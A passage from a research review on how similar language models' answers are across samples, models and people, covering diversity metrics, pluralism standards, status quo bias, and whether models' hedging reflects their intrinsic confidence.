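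The evidence that the wordings produced new ideas is weaker. Under the most effective ones, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers that the labeling model could classify, but the share it could not classify rose from 20 percent to between 39 and 45 percent. The effective number of ideas, a count that gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several ways of increasing variety without retraining, across ten models, and found that their effects were limited, differed greatly between models, and often came with worse analogies.

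### The revised paper

Jiang and colleagues posted a revised version on October 6, 2026, the month after the critique, with different wording on all three disputed points. They now describe the river and the weaver as "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", which limits the claim to a flattened picture of the data rather than the answers as a whole. They call the figure of 0.1 to 0.2 for unrelated answers "not a matched baseline". They originally wrote that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level", but now accept methods that change how software samples from a model as "part of the solution".

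The revised paper keeps its main measurements, and an appendix still calls the river and weaver a "dichotomy". It does not cite the critique, and the dates alone can't show that the critique led to the revision. The two teams' positions are now closer than their titles suggest. Both find that models repeat themselves, and neither has measured how much people would repeat one another on the same queries.

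### People given the same task

Without that measurement, the river comparison is hard to interpret. It goes back to Heraclitus, and a large group of human writers might well choose it often. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) argues more generally that a model's diversity score cannot show whether sharing a model makes people's ideas more alike than they would be anyway.

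In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and seven models from different companies. They scored variability as 1 minus cosine similarity, so higher numbers mean more varied answers. When the task was to think of unusual uses for objects such as a fork or a pair of pants, people's answers averaged 0.738 and the models' averaged 0.459. For listing ten unrelated words, the averages were 0.819 and 0.665. The models' individual answers were about as original as people's, so a user who saw only one answer would have no reason to suspect that other users were getting similar ones.

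Wenger and Kenett found that the gap between people and models remained when they compared only one-word uses (0.850 for people and 0.708 for models), so the length and grammatical form of models' answers don't fully explain it. To check whether participants' own use of chatbots had affected the results, they also looked at data from earlier studies, collected in person before chatbots were common, and got roughly similar results. Telling the models to be as bold as possible and promising them $200 for the best score raised their variability from 0.459 to 0.576. Asking for bland, generic answers also raised it, to 0.492, so part of the increase may have little to do with the request for creativity.

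That study compares models with one another, while *NoveltyBench* comes closer to testing what one model does when asked repeatedly. Eight of the researchers answered 100 prompts, and the study compared their answers with eight from each of three leading models of the time. The people gave more distinct answers, although they all worked or studied at the same university and a broader group would probably have varied more. When the researchers showed the models their previous answers and asked for a different one, the models roughly matched the people, so they could produce that variety, but a user had to ask for it.

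A larger test in the same paper drew ten answers per prompt from 20 models. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76. Small models often gave more varied answers than large ones from the same family. The smallest Gemma 2 model averaged 5.66 and the largest 3.03. But variety can also come from poor answers. Llama 3.2 1B had the most distinct answers, at 6.74, yet scored only 2.81 out of 10 on a measure that combines variety with quality, below GPT-4o's 3.27. All of these models are now old, so the rankings are weak evidence about current products.

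The pattern also holds for longer texts. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared stories by ten models with human stories from a Reddit forum for writing prompts. The models' stories were more alike by both human judgment and automatic measures. Neither raising the temperature nor telling models what to avoid solved the problem. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. In *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (2025), students and models wrote short descriptions of what a piece of software should do for its users. The students scored 98.58 percent for diversity, and Claude 3 Sonnet scored 44.23 percent.

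*Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025), however, found that four GPT models used a more diverse vocabulary than human writers, although some earlier studies had found the opposite. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that different models express similar meanings in different forms, and that a single similarity score hides this. Varied wording can therefore make answers look more independent than they are.

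The right human comparison also depends on whether the model is standing in for one person or a group. Someone who recommends a particular car today will probably recommend it again tomorrow, while a group of people will name many cars. If a chatbot is like one adviser, its repetition is ordinary. But a popular chatbot advises millions of people, who may each take its choice for an independent opinion. The group is the better comparison for undisclosed narrowness, because the concern is whether readers learn that others would have answered differently.

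### Alike, correct and disclosed are separate questions

Repeated sampling can show that a model's answers are alike without showing whether they should be. Repetition is ideal when a question has one correct answer, and it can be harmless even when several are correct. When GPT-4o was asked to name a winner of the Fields Medal, a prize in mathematics, it named Maryam Mirzakhani in four of the five replies that *NoveltyBench* prints. The eight people who were asked the same question named seven different mathematicians. All these answers are correct, so the repetition doesn't harm a user who needs only one name.

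For other tasks, people are the wrong standard for judging how diverse a model's answers should be. GPT-4o's five printed rolls of an imaginary 20-sided die were 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. The people also favored high numbers, with six of their eight rolls at 13 or above. A fair die lands on 13 or above 40 percent of the time, so a model could match human diversity on this prompt and still simulate a fair die poorly.

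Agreement also doesn't show that an answer is correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a test with four options, models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Checking one chatbot's answer against another's may therefore provide less independent confirmation than it seems to.

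Similarity scores also don't measure whether an answer mentions alternatives. When *NoveltyBench* asked for the best car to get in 2023, all five of GPT-4o's printed replies recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid, while eight people recommended eight different cars. Three of the replies opened with phrases like "If I had to give you just one suggestion", which suggests that other choices would be reasonable. The other two called the car an excellent choice. Counting distinct answers puts all five in one group, although they might give a reader different impressions of how settled the question is.

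## Comparison with people and with web search

To judge whether a model's answers are too narrow, researchers need something outside the model to compare them with. They have used the claims in web pages about the same topic and the range of opinions that people hold.

### Counting claims

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the Copenhagen announcement, since retitled, compares models with web pages. The researchers asked 27 models about 155 topics, including free speech, the Berlin Wall and K-pop, using 200 differently worded prompts for each topic, such as a request for an essay. Each model answered each prompt once from memory and once with retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages on the web and adds them to the prompt. This produced 1.7 million answers.

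A language model split the answers into about 70 million claims, and another program grouped claims that implied each other. Similar wording was not enough to group two claims, because a claim and its negation can be worded almost identically. For example, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with "Claude Shannon is not the father of information theory".

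The diversity score comes from ecology, where it measures the variety of species in a sample. If p is the share of all claims that belong to one group, and Σ adds up the groups, then

diversity = exp(−Σ p × log p)

A model that makes 1,000 different claims equally often scores 1,000, and the score falls if it makes a few of those claims much more often than the rest. The 60, 30 and 10 percent split in Question 1 scores 2.45 rather than 3, and the unanimous answers to Question 2 score 1.

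A more varied source needs a larger sample to capture its rare claims. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated how much of each source's range their samples had captured, and trimmed the more complete samples to match the least complete sample from a model. The web sample was less complete than the models' samples, so its score is probably too low.

### Forty search results against 27 models

The web sample, up to 40 top Google results for each topic, scored 3,110 on average, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. Search was therefore at least 18.7 percent more diverse than every model. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) reports that chatbots were 18.7 percent less diverse than search, but the correct figure for GPT-5 is 15.7 percent.

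The diversity of answers has risen over the past three years in every model family except Qwen, and GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o. When Wright and colleagues measured the same answers by average cosine similarity, most of the increase disappeared. This may help explain why Schaeffer and colleagues found that newer models gave no more varied answers than older ones, although the tasks also differed.

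Smaller models were more diverse than larger ones. Compared with medium-sized models, which averaged about 910 without retrieval, small models scored 219 points higher and large ones 186 lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize more and so return to the same text. Retrieval added about 657 points to an average of 940, with larger gains for countries' topics where the search results were more varied (a correlation of 0.73). The searches ran from the United States.

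The models' claims also leaned toward what English speakers write. For five of eight countries, claims about national figures and events matched English Wikipedia significantly more than Wikipedia in the local language. The reverse was not true for any country.

Nobody reads 200 answers or 40 web pages on one topic, so these scores describe what many users would see between them, not how one answer compares with one web page. Most of the claims are also compatible with each other. For example, the date the Berlin Wall fell and the reason it went up both add to the score. A false claim adds as much as a true one. The study therefore shows that people who rely on chatbots will collectively encounter less information than people who search, but it doesn't show that chatbots leave out unresolved disagreements. It also tested no model newer than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

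### Three standards for contested questions

Opinions need a different standard, because there are several defensible ways to treat a disagreement. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three. Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of ideas a society considers acceptable, means presenting all the reasonable views. Distributional pluralism means giving each view as often as the population holds it. Steerable pluralism means faithfully adopting a particular view on request. The three lead to different behavior on Question 2, where experts split evenly between A and B.

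| Standard | What the model does | What one user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Explains in every answer that experts are split between A and B | Both views |
| Distributional | Answers A in half of conversations and B in the other half | One view |
| Steerable | Argues for A or for B when asked | The view requested |

A model that meets the distributional standard varies its answers across users without telling them so. If opinion is evenly split between A and B, about half its users get A, half get B, and neither group learns of the other answer. This is useful for simulating a survey but not for advising a person. The Overton standard does address the complaint about single answers, because it requires each response to cover the range of reasonable answers.

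A model that meets the Overton standard may still look narrow when sampled repeatedly, because it gives the same list of views every time. Lake et al. (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, attribute most of the apparent loss of diversity after post-training to the removal of poor content and to longer answers that combine what a base model would have spread over several. If they are right, comparing whole answers exaggerates the narrowing, and counting the views within a single answer is a better test.

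### Do answers present the reasonable views?

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, with 1,208 people representative of the US population, 60 questions and eight models. They scored how much of the range of viewpoints each model's answers represented, from 0 to 1. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 scoring highest. Post-trained models may well combine several of a base model's answers, as Lake et al. argue, but their answers still leave out much of what people think.

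A neutral tone doesn't ensure that a model covers many viewpoints. In *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), models that covered more viewpoints tended to be less politically neutral (the correlation was moderate). *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* broke people's online discussions into separate claims and checked how many of them models covered. Models covered fewer when the user stated a belief, so people who already hold a view may hear less about the alternatives.

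In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,039 essays by writers invited to take part in 195 New York Times debates, and gave the same questions to models from five companies. Within a debate, 65.3 percent of the writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine writers made that argument, while others wrote about advertising, religious ritual or cultural differences.

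The size of this gap depends partly on what the study compared. Editors who organize a debate presumably look for people who disagree, so a random group of informed people would probably repeat one another more. The 3.4 percent figure also uses only one representative argument per model, so it misses any variety among that model's answers. But the gap was still large in longer essays from the Boston Review, with 78.6 percent for people and 18.4 percent for models.

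Asking each model for a varied set of essays raised the share of unique arguments to between 45 percent for GPT and 82 percent for Gemini. A typical model then covered about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. Together, the five models covered 98.1 percent of the arguments made by several writers and 67.8 percent of those made by only one. An argument that only one person makes may be an insight or a mistake, so it is hard to say how much a reader loses by missing it.

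### Do answers match the population?

The first large tests of this standard used opinion surveys. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that models disproportionately reflected the views of certain demographic groups, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. That same year, Durmus and colleagues extended the approach to surveys from many countries.

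Later studies asked models to answer as members of a particular group. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compared GPT-4 and Llama models' answers on abortion and immigration with those of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. Even when a model picked a group's majority answer, it often gave that answer much more consistently than the group's members did. Preference training can similarly exaggerate a modest majority among raters.

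*How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) compared six models with 978 survey respondents. The models overstated concern among less concerned groups and understated it among more concerned groups. Their answers also showed the same difference between men and women in every ethnic group, which was accurate for White and Hispanic Americans but not for Black Americans.

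Some of this flattening may come from prediction itself rather than from language models. A method that predicts each person's most likely answer will miss the people who answer differently. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that language models preserved 84 to 85 percent of the variance in people's answers, while a random forest, a standard statistical method, preserved 72 percent. The best language model predicted only 52.1 percent of answers correctly, too few to replace a survey.

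All these tests ask a model to imitate someone, which ordinary users rarely request. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) gave people and models the same prompts in 13 languages, providing the human comparison that the Hivemind dispute lacked. Answers from the same model had an average cosine similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people. Comparing different models with each other is a fairer match for comparing different people, and it reduces the gap to 0.093. Models' answers were more alike than people's in every language except Basque, where people's answers were more alike. Cosine similarity can't show how much of the gap comes from ideas and how much from style.

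Post-training seems to make models match a population's answers less closely. Sorensen's later thesis, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, reports that base models match varied human answers better than models trained to follow instructions, although base models are harder to use.

### Can a model take another side?

The same thesis found that instruction training also makes models worse at adopting a given perspective. Kim and colleagues' essay study gives an example. They gave each model a sketch of a human writer's main argument, background and tone, and asked for an essay from that writer's point of view. Among essays that shared a main argument, 41.0 percent of the human writers' supporting reasons were unique, compared with an average of 18.4 percent when one model wrote on behalf of different people.

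The models could therefore argue for the position they were given, but they tended to defend it in the same way regardless of who was supposed to be speaking. People more often cited a specific case or remedy, such as bicycle lanes physically separated from traffic, while models used general principles more often. A user who asks for the other side will get arguments for it, but perhaps not the ones its supporters find most convincing.

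### Existing policies and new ones

Some forms of narrowness can be detected without comparing chatbots with anything else. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović gave chatbots the same policy trade-off twice and changed only which option was already in place. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a case in which a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 percent. The chatbot advised against it. When the pause was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

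*Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* used 24 scenarios of this kind, with the trade-off in each ranging from 1 to 100 percent. Six chatbots answered every version twice, once with the plan described as new and once as existing, for a total of 28,800 answers. They supported existing plans 70 percent of the time and new ones 34 percent of the time, according to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026). Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2 percent of the variation, so they largely share the tendency to favor existing plans.

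Resampling would not reveal this kind of undisclosed variation. A chatbot might reject a new plan 100 times out of 100, and the user could not tell from those answers that it would have defended the same plan if it had already been in force.

The cause is less certain, because a model that simply leaned toward "no" would also reject both the pause and its repeal in the wind turbine example. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) examined this possibility. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models tested favored "no" even when the question was reworded so that "yes" meant what "no" had meant before, and they preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Some caution about change is also reasonable, because an existing policy has a track record and repealing it has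 costs. Wynes accepts that a preference for the status quo could be good in other areas, such as proven medical advice.

Advice about recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the bias. Chatbots were more likely to recommend an electric car to someone in Norway, where electric cars are common, than to someone in Canada. In both countries, though, they recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them.

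### Is the usual answer the most acceptable one?

Chatbots may repeat an answer because it is the most common one in their training text, because raters like it best, or because most of the public would accept it. These explanations predict different things, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) found a common bias when GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok were asked to divide social budgets for Spain and Germany. It traces the bias to public discussion, where housing and youth unemployment are more prominent than pensions and routine health spending. The paper argues that a pattern shared by all the models must come from their training text rather than from post-training. But companies also use similar post-training methods, so agreement between finished chatbots cannot separate the two causes. Comparing each chatbot with its base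 model would be a better test, and Sorensen's results suggest that post-training contributes.

More direct evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who gave essays to six automatic evaluators of the kind that stand in for human raters, including reward models. All six tended to score essays with common arguments above those with unique ones. For human essays, a Skywork reward model did so in 74.7 percent of debates. Common arguments may be better, and an evaluator designed to judge argument quality also scored them higher in 62 percent of debates. Either way, training on such scores would push models toward arguments that are already common.

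The models' essays were also milder. On questions with two clear sides, 76.1 percent of human essays took a strong position, compared with 63.4 percent of the models' essays. When asked for variety, the models supported the proposition about as often as people did (49.6 and 49.7 percent), but still only 66.4 percent of their essays took a strong position. If training rewards answers that few people object to, it would likely make the essays milder. Company rules on contested topics could have the same effect.

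Chatbots' answers match public opinion less well. Chatbots recommended fewer electric cars than people buy, and many earlier studies found that models lean left on political questionnaires. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) shows that this lean depends on the test, since models appear progressive on abstract questions but centrist on concrete policy decisions. On climate, *AI and Climate Change Discourse*, by Locatelli, Dutenhefner and colleagues, compared models with a 2024 international survey and found no significant bias toward particular demographic groups. A model's usual answer is therefore better described as a common argument in a moderate form than as the majority opinion.

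### When balance misleads

Presenting more views can also mislead. An answer that gave equal space to arguments for and against the claim that humans cause climate change would suggest a scientific dispute that does not exist. A critic could fairly say that a model trained to meet the Overton standard would routinely give such answers.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) replies that a test of coverage also needs a test of validity. Coverage is the share of supported or defensible views that an answer includes, and validity is the share of the answer's views that are supported or defensible. If a question has four defensible views and an answer gives three of them plus two baseless ones, its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5. More baseless views would lower validity without improving coverage.

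This reply depends on who decides what counts as defensible. A list of every view that a sizable group holds would include denial of climate change. Limiting the list to views that the evidence allows requires someone to judge the evidence, and people may dispute that judgment. The two formulas also give every view equal weight, so an answer could score perfectly on both while treating a position held by 1 percent of experts like one held by 99 percent. A fair answer would also need to show how much support each view has.

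*EcoEval*, a set of tests for climate questions, scores models separately on giving correct information and on expressing balanced views about policy. Chatbots have problems with both. A report by UNESCO and University College London found that users could easily pressure models into giving false climate information, according to Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*. On policy, where reasonable people disagree, research described in The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* found that chatbots emphasized what governments should do and played down the role of businesses and investors. Changing sides can help a user explore a policy debate, but it is a fault when the question is whether the planet is warming.

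## Comparing what models say with how much their answers vary

Researchers can test whether a chatbot fails to disclose that its answers vary by checking whether the wording of a single answer reflects how often its answers to the same question contradict each other. This test doesn't require people or web pages.

### The faithfulness score

Yona and colleagues turned this check into a formula in 2024. They split a response into separate claims and give each claim a decisiveness and an intrinsic confidence, both from 0 to 1. Then

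faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

The bars take the absolute value of the gap, so a needless hedge lowers the score as much as a missing hedge with the same size of gap. The formula averages the gaps over the claims in the response. In the example of 100 conversations, a flat "A" in reply to Question 1 has a decisiveness of 1 and an intrinsic confidence of 0.6. The gap is 0.4, so the response scores 0.6. The table is based on the assumption that readers take "probably" to mean 70 percent and "possibly" to mean 40 percent.

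| Question and answer | Decisiveness | Intrinsic confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, "A" | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Question 1, "Probably A" | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Question 1, "C" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Question 2, "A" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 2, "Possibly A" | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

If the chatbot answers Question 1 flatly in all 100 conversations, its average is 0.46, because 30 users get B with a score of 0.3 and 10 get C with a score of 0.1.

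In the experiments, a language model rated decisiveness, and its ratings of common hedges generally matched a survey of how people understand them. The intrinsic confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels for 100 answers. The team considered only explicit hedges, not answers such as "either A or B", which can give a reader more information than "probably A".

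The tests used factual questions with one correct answer and covered five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three early Gemini models). The models never hedged when given an ordinary prompt. Yet on the harder set of questions, even the most consistent model had an average intrinsic confidence of only about 0.8.

### What a score of 0.7 is worth

A simple average of faithfulness would overrate consistent models. A model that never hedges scores exactly its average intrinsic confidence, so it could get 0.8 without expressing any uncertainty. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bands of intrinsic confidence, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1, and give each band equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.05 in the lowest band, 0.15 in the next, and so on up to 0.95 in the highest, which averages 0.5.

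On this measure, the five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt, and the best score with an instruction to hedge was 0.70. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues put current models at 0.5 to 0.7 and conclude that models' wording aligns only weakly with their intrinsic confidence. That range matches the 2024 results almost exactly, so we can learn little from it about how newer models differ from older ones.

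The same paper treats 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording has nothing to do with its confidence. A model that states everything flatly does score 0.5, but other models with equally uninformative wording score higher. One that gave every claim a decisiveness of 0.5 would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75, higher than any result in the 2024 table. A constant decisiveness of 0.9 would score 0.59. A model could therefore rise from 0.5 to 0.6 just by becoming slightly less assertive about everything. The 2024 conclusion still holds because the researchers also plotted decisiveness against confidence and found a weak correlation. The models that hedged would often hedge on stable answers and state unstable ones flatly.

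The measure can also score a model too low. Some models never have low intrinsic confidence, which leaves the lower bands empty. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) points out that filling empty bands with 0.5 penalizes such a model even when its wording matches its confidence perfectly. If its confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1, it has four perfect bands and six filled ones, and scores 0.7. The paper's revised measure averages only over the model's own range of confidence. This removes the penalty but gives a constant hedge an even higher score. Over the range from 0.6 to 1, a constant decisiveness of 0.8 would score 0.9. Both versions of the measure therefore need to be reported with a correlation.

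### Do hedges mean anything on a model's own terms?

These scores are based on the assumption that a model's "perhaps" means what people mean by it. A model might instead have its own code, reliably using "perhaps" for answers it would repeat 90 percent of the time, for example. Readers could learn such a code. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for one in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets.

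The researchers told the models to hedge when uncertain, then averaged the intrinsic confidence of the sentences containing each hedge. If "I think" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, its value is 0.8. Readers could use hedges to judge a model's confidence only if each hedge kept its value from one subject to another and different hedges had clearly different values.

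Neither condition held well. A hedge's value predicted the confidence of new sentences from the same dataset with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When the value came from another dataset, the error was 0.12 to 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. For several models, the values were higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, so "probably" went with more stable answers on easy material than on hard. The values also differed little within a dataset, with a standard deviation of only 8 to 29 percent of their average.

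In 11 of the 13 models, the ranking of hedges from least to most confident had an average correlation of at least 0.68 between datasets. But Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a kind of hedge. When unhedged answers were left out, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it didn't change for one small model. Most of the information is therefore in whether a model hedges at all, and readers gain little from working out whether "likely" is stronger than "I believe". Larger models used hedges more consistently but were no better at distinguishing between them.

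Liu and Cohan reject the idea that the values are bunched because the models were confident about nearly everything. They note that confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each task, but a few unstable answers are enough to produce that range. The full distribution would show how much variation in confidence the hedges could have reflected.

### Reasoning models sound more doubtful

Models that work through a problem in writing have more opportunities to express doubt. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) scored the individual steps of this written reasoning across seven models and five datasets of mathematical, scientific, legal and other reasoning problems.

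They measured intrinsic confidence in three ways. One used the probabilities of the tokens in each step, and another combined those probabilities with the model's internal activity. The third kept the model's reasoning up to a given step, generated ten new continuations, and counted how many were consistent with the original step. Average faithfulness for the two main models ranged from 0.66 to 0.78 on the revised measure, which is unimpressive given what a model can score by always hedging to the same degree.

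Across individual steps, the decisiveness of the wording had a correlation of 0.45 with confidence based on token probabilities, 0.21 with confidence based on internal activity, and 0.16 with consistency under resampling. For the working as a whole, the correlation with consistency under resampling was only 0.10. Of the three measures, consistency under resampling comes closest to measuring undisclosed variation, and decisiveness was only weakly related to it.

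In a direct comparison, reasoning training lowered faithfulness. The team compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained on long solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training. Its confidence, measured from internal activity, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89, so its faithfulness fell from 0.82 to 0.53. The trained model hesitated and corrected itself more in its working, but this was only weakly related to how stable the steps were.

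Yona and colleagues (2026) cite earlier studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models. Both results may hold, because a model can hedge needlessly in its reasoning and still state a sensible confidence at the end. But the comparison weakens the argument that a model is concealing doubt when its reasoning trace contains "wait, I'm not sure" and its final answer expresses no doubt. The hedge may be a habit of style learned from other traces, and the final answer may better reflect the model's actual uncertainty.

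### Can a model describe its own range of answers?

A hedge indicates that an answer might be wrong but doesn't name the alternatives. Kirchhof and colleagues, most of them at Apple, use a masked-word measure called SelfReflect to test whether a summary also conveys those alternatives. For example, a judge model guesses a blanked-out name for the main city of France. Given 50 sampled answers, it assigns some probability to Toulouse and Marseille, but given only the summary "Paris", it assigns them almost none. The score is roughly the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one prediction into the other, averaged over many words, answers and questions. Lower scores are better, and a summary as informative to the judge as the samples would score zero.

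The measure is sensitive to small omissions. It rated a complete summary better than one that left out some possibilities in 94 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent for a language model simply asked to rate the summaries. The measure agreed with the majority of human raters (0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect) about as closely as individual raters agreed with each other (0.72). It was less reliable about probabilities, rating "most likely X, but possibly Y" better than a bare "X or Y" 74 percent of the time.

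Kirchhof and colleagues then tested 16 ordinary models and four reasoning models on 3,000 factual questions. Each model gave a plain answer, reasoned about its possible answers and then tried to describe them all, and separately summarized a set of its own sampled answers. The scores below are in thousandths.

| Model | Plain answer | Description after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
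| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 120 | 96 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning model) | 96 | 105 | 90 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning model) | 103 | 104 | 89 |

For 13 of the 16 ordinary models and all four reasoning models, the description scored worse than a single answer. Summaries of 20 samples scored better than a single answer for every model except the smallest. The improvements look small, but on a subset of questions, human-written summaries of Qwen2.5 72B's samples scored only 90, compared with 88 for the model's own summaries.

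The plain answer is hard to beat partly because it is the ideal summary when a model always gives the same answer. Gemma 3 27B did so on 71 percent of questions, and the smallest Qwen model on 7 percent. On 46 percent of questions, Qwen2.5 72B gave only one answer in its plain reply although its samples contained different answers. This is a direct estimate of undisclosed variation, though for an older model on difficult trivia. When the model tried to describe its range of answers, it made the opposite error on 36 percent of questions, offering several possibilities although its samples contained only one.

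The model was therefore listing answers that seemed plausible rather than reporting what it would itself say, so a reader who took the list as a report of the model's uncertainty would often be misled. Such a list can still be useful. A language model judged that the correct answer appeared in 71 percent of plain replies, 74 percent of descriptions after reasoning and 76 percent of summaries of samples.

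### Putting known uncertainty into words

The summaries of samples suggest that models can express uncertainty when they are shown the evidence. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) found a limit to this in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. They gave nine models 100 estimates, drawn from a known distribution, of the probability of an event such as a flood. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another phrase for how certain the estimate was.

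GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood, and its phrases were within about 0.08 of the probabilities experts attach to them. Only two other models reached 0.7. For certainty, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 and no model exceeded 0.40. Giving the models the exact parameters of the distribution didn't help, so they had trouble choosing the words rather than working out the numbers.

The certainty scoring is harsher on the models than it needs to be. Even the widest distributions in the study were fairly narrow. For an event with a probability near one half, the widest had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points and the narrowest had one under 2. Someone could reasonably call all of these "somewhat certain", but the scoring penalizes models that use few of the available phrases. When the researchers scored certainty by the variance of each distribution instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

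To disclose the split in Question 1, a model mainly needs the first skill, turning 60 percent into "probably". At least one recent model can do this when it is given the number. The remaining question is whether a model can get the number from its own state.

### A signal that the wording leaves out

There is good evidence that models contain information about their reliability that doesn't appear in their answers. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model only to predict Classical Chinese and measured its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. Prompts about invented historical events had 2.39 times the perplexity of prompts about real ones. The ratio was 4.24 when the prompt added a false detail to a real event, such as saying that the poet Su Shi passed the imperial examination and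 presented the art of flying.

The model's hedges did not follow this signal. It hedged in 8.3 percent of its answers to familiar kinds of questions and 3.5 percent of its answers to unfamiliar ones. This difference is only suggestive because it comes from successive snapshots of a single training run. A plausible explanation is that the model learned hedging as a form of politeness, since ministers in classical texts often say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed answer. The study tested eight small models across three languages. Six distinguished real from invented history, but none expressed the difference in words. All eight were base models, so the experiment shows that text prediction alone doesn't produce faithful hedging, but it doesn't show what post-training can add.

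Work on larger models uses linear probes, which are weighted sums of the numbers inside a model, with the weights fitted to predict something, usually whether an answer is correct. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.044 for a probe and 0.093 for the forecasting model's stated probability. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found a similar advantage for probes in a reasoning model answering factual questions, and *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found one in all three subject areas it tested.

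Two studies suggest why the stated figure is worse. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), the pattern of internal activity that predicts accuracy is almost unrelated to the pattern that predicts stated confidence, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes could detect that a model was working from corrupted input, but the model's stated confidence reflected a yes-or-no judgment of whether the result looked plausible, not the quality of the work that produced it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) calls this a "readout failure", because the signal exists but does not reach the text.

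The word "know" in some of these titles overstates what the method can show. A researcher fits a probe using hundreds or thousands of answers already labeled right or wrong, and the model has no such labels when it replies. The probe can therefore find information in the model that the model itself may be unable to report. Most of these probes also predict whether an answer is correct, which is different from whether the model would give the same answer again.

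### Does the model have access to the signal?

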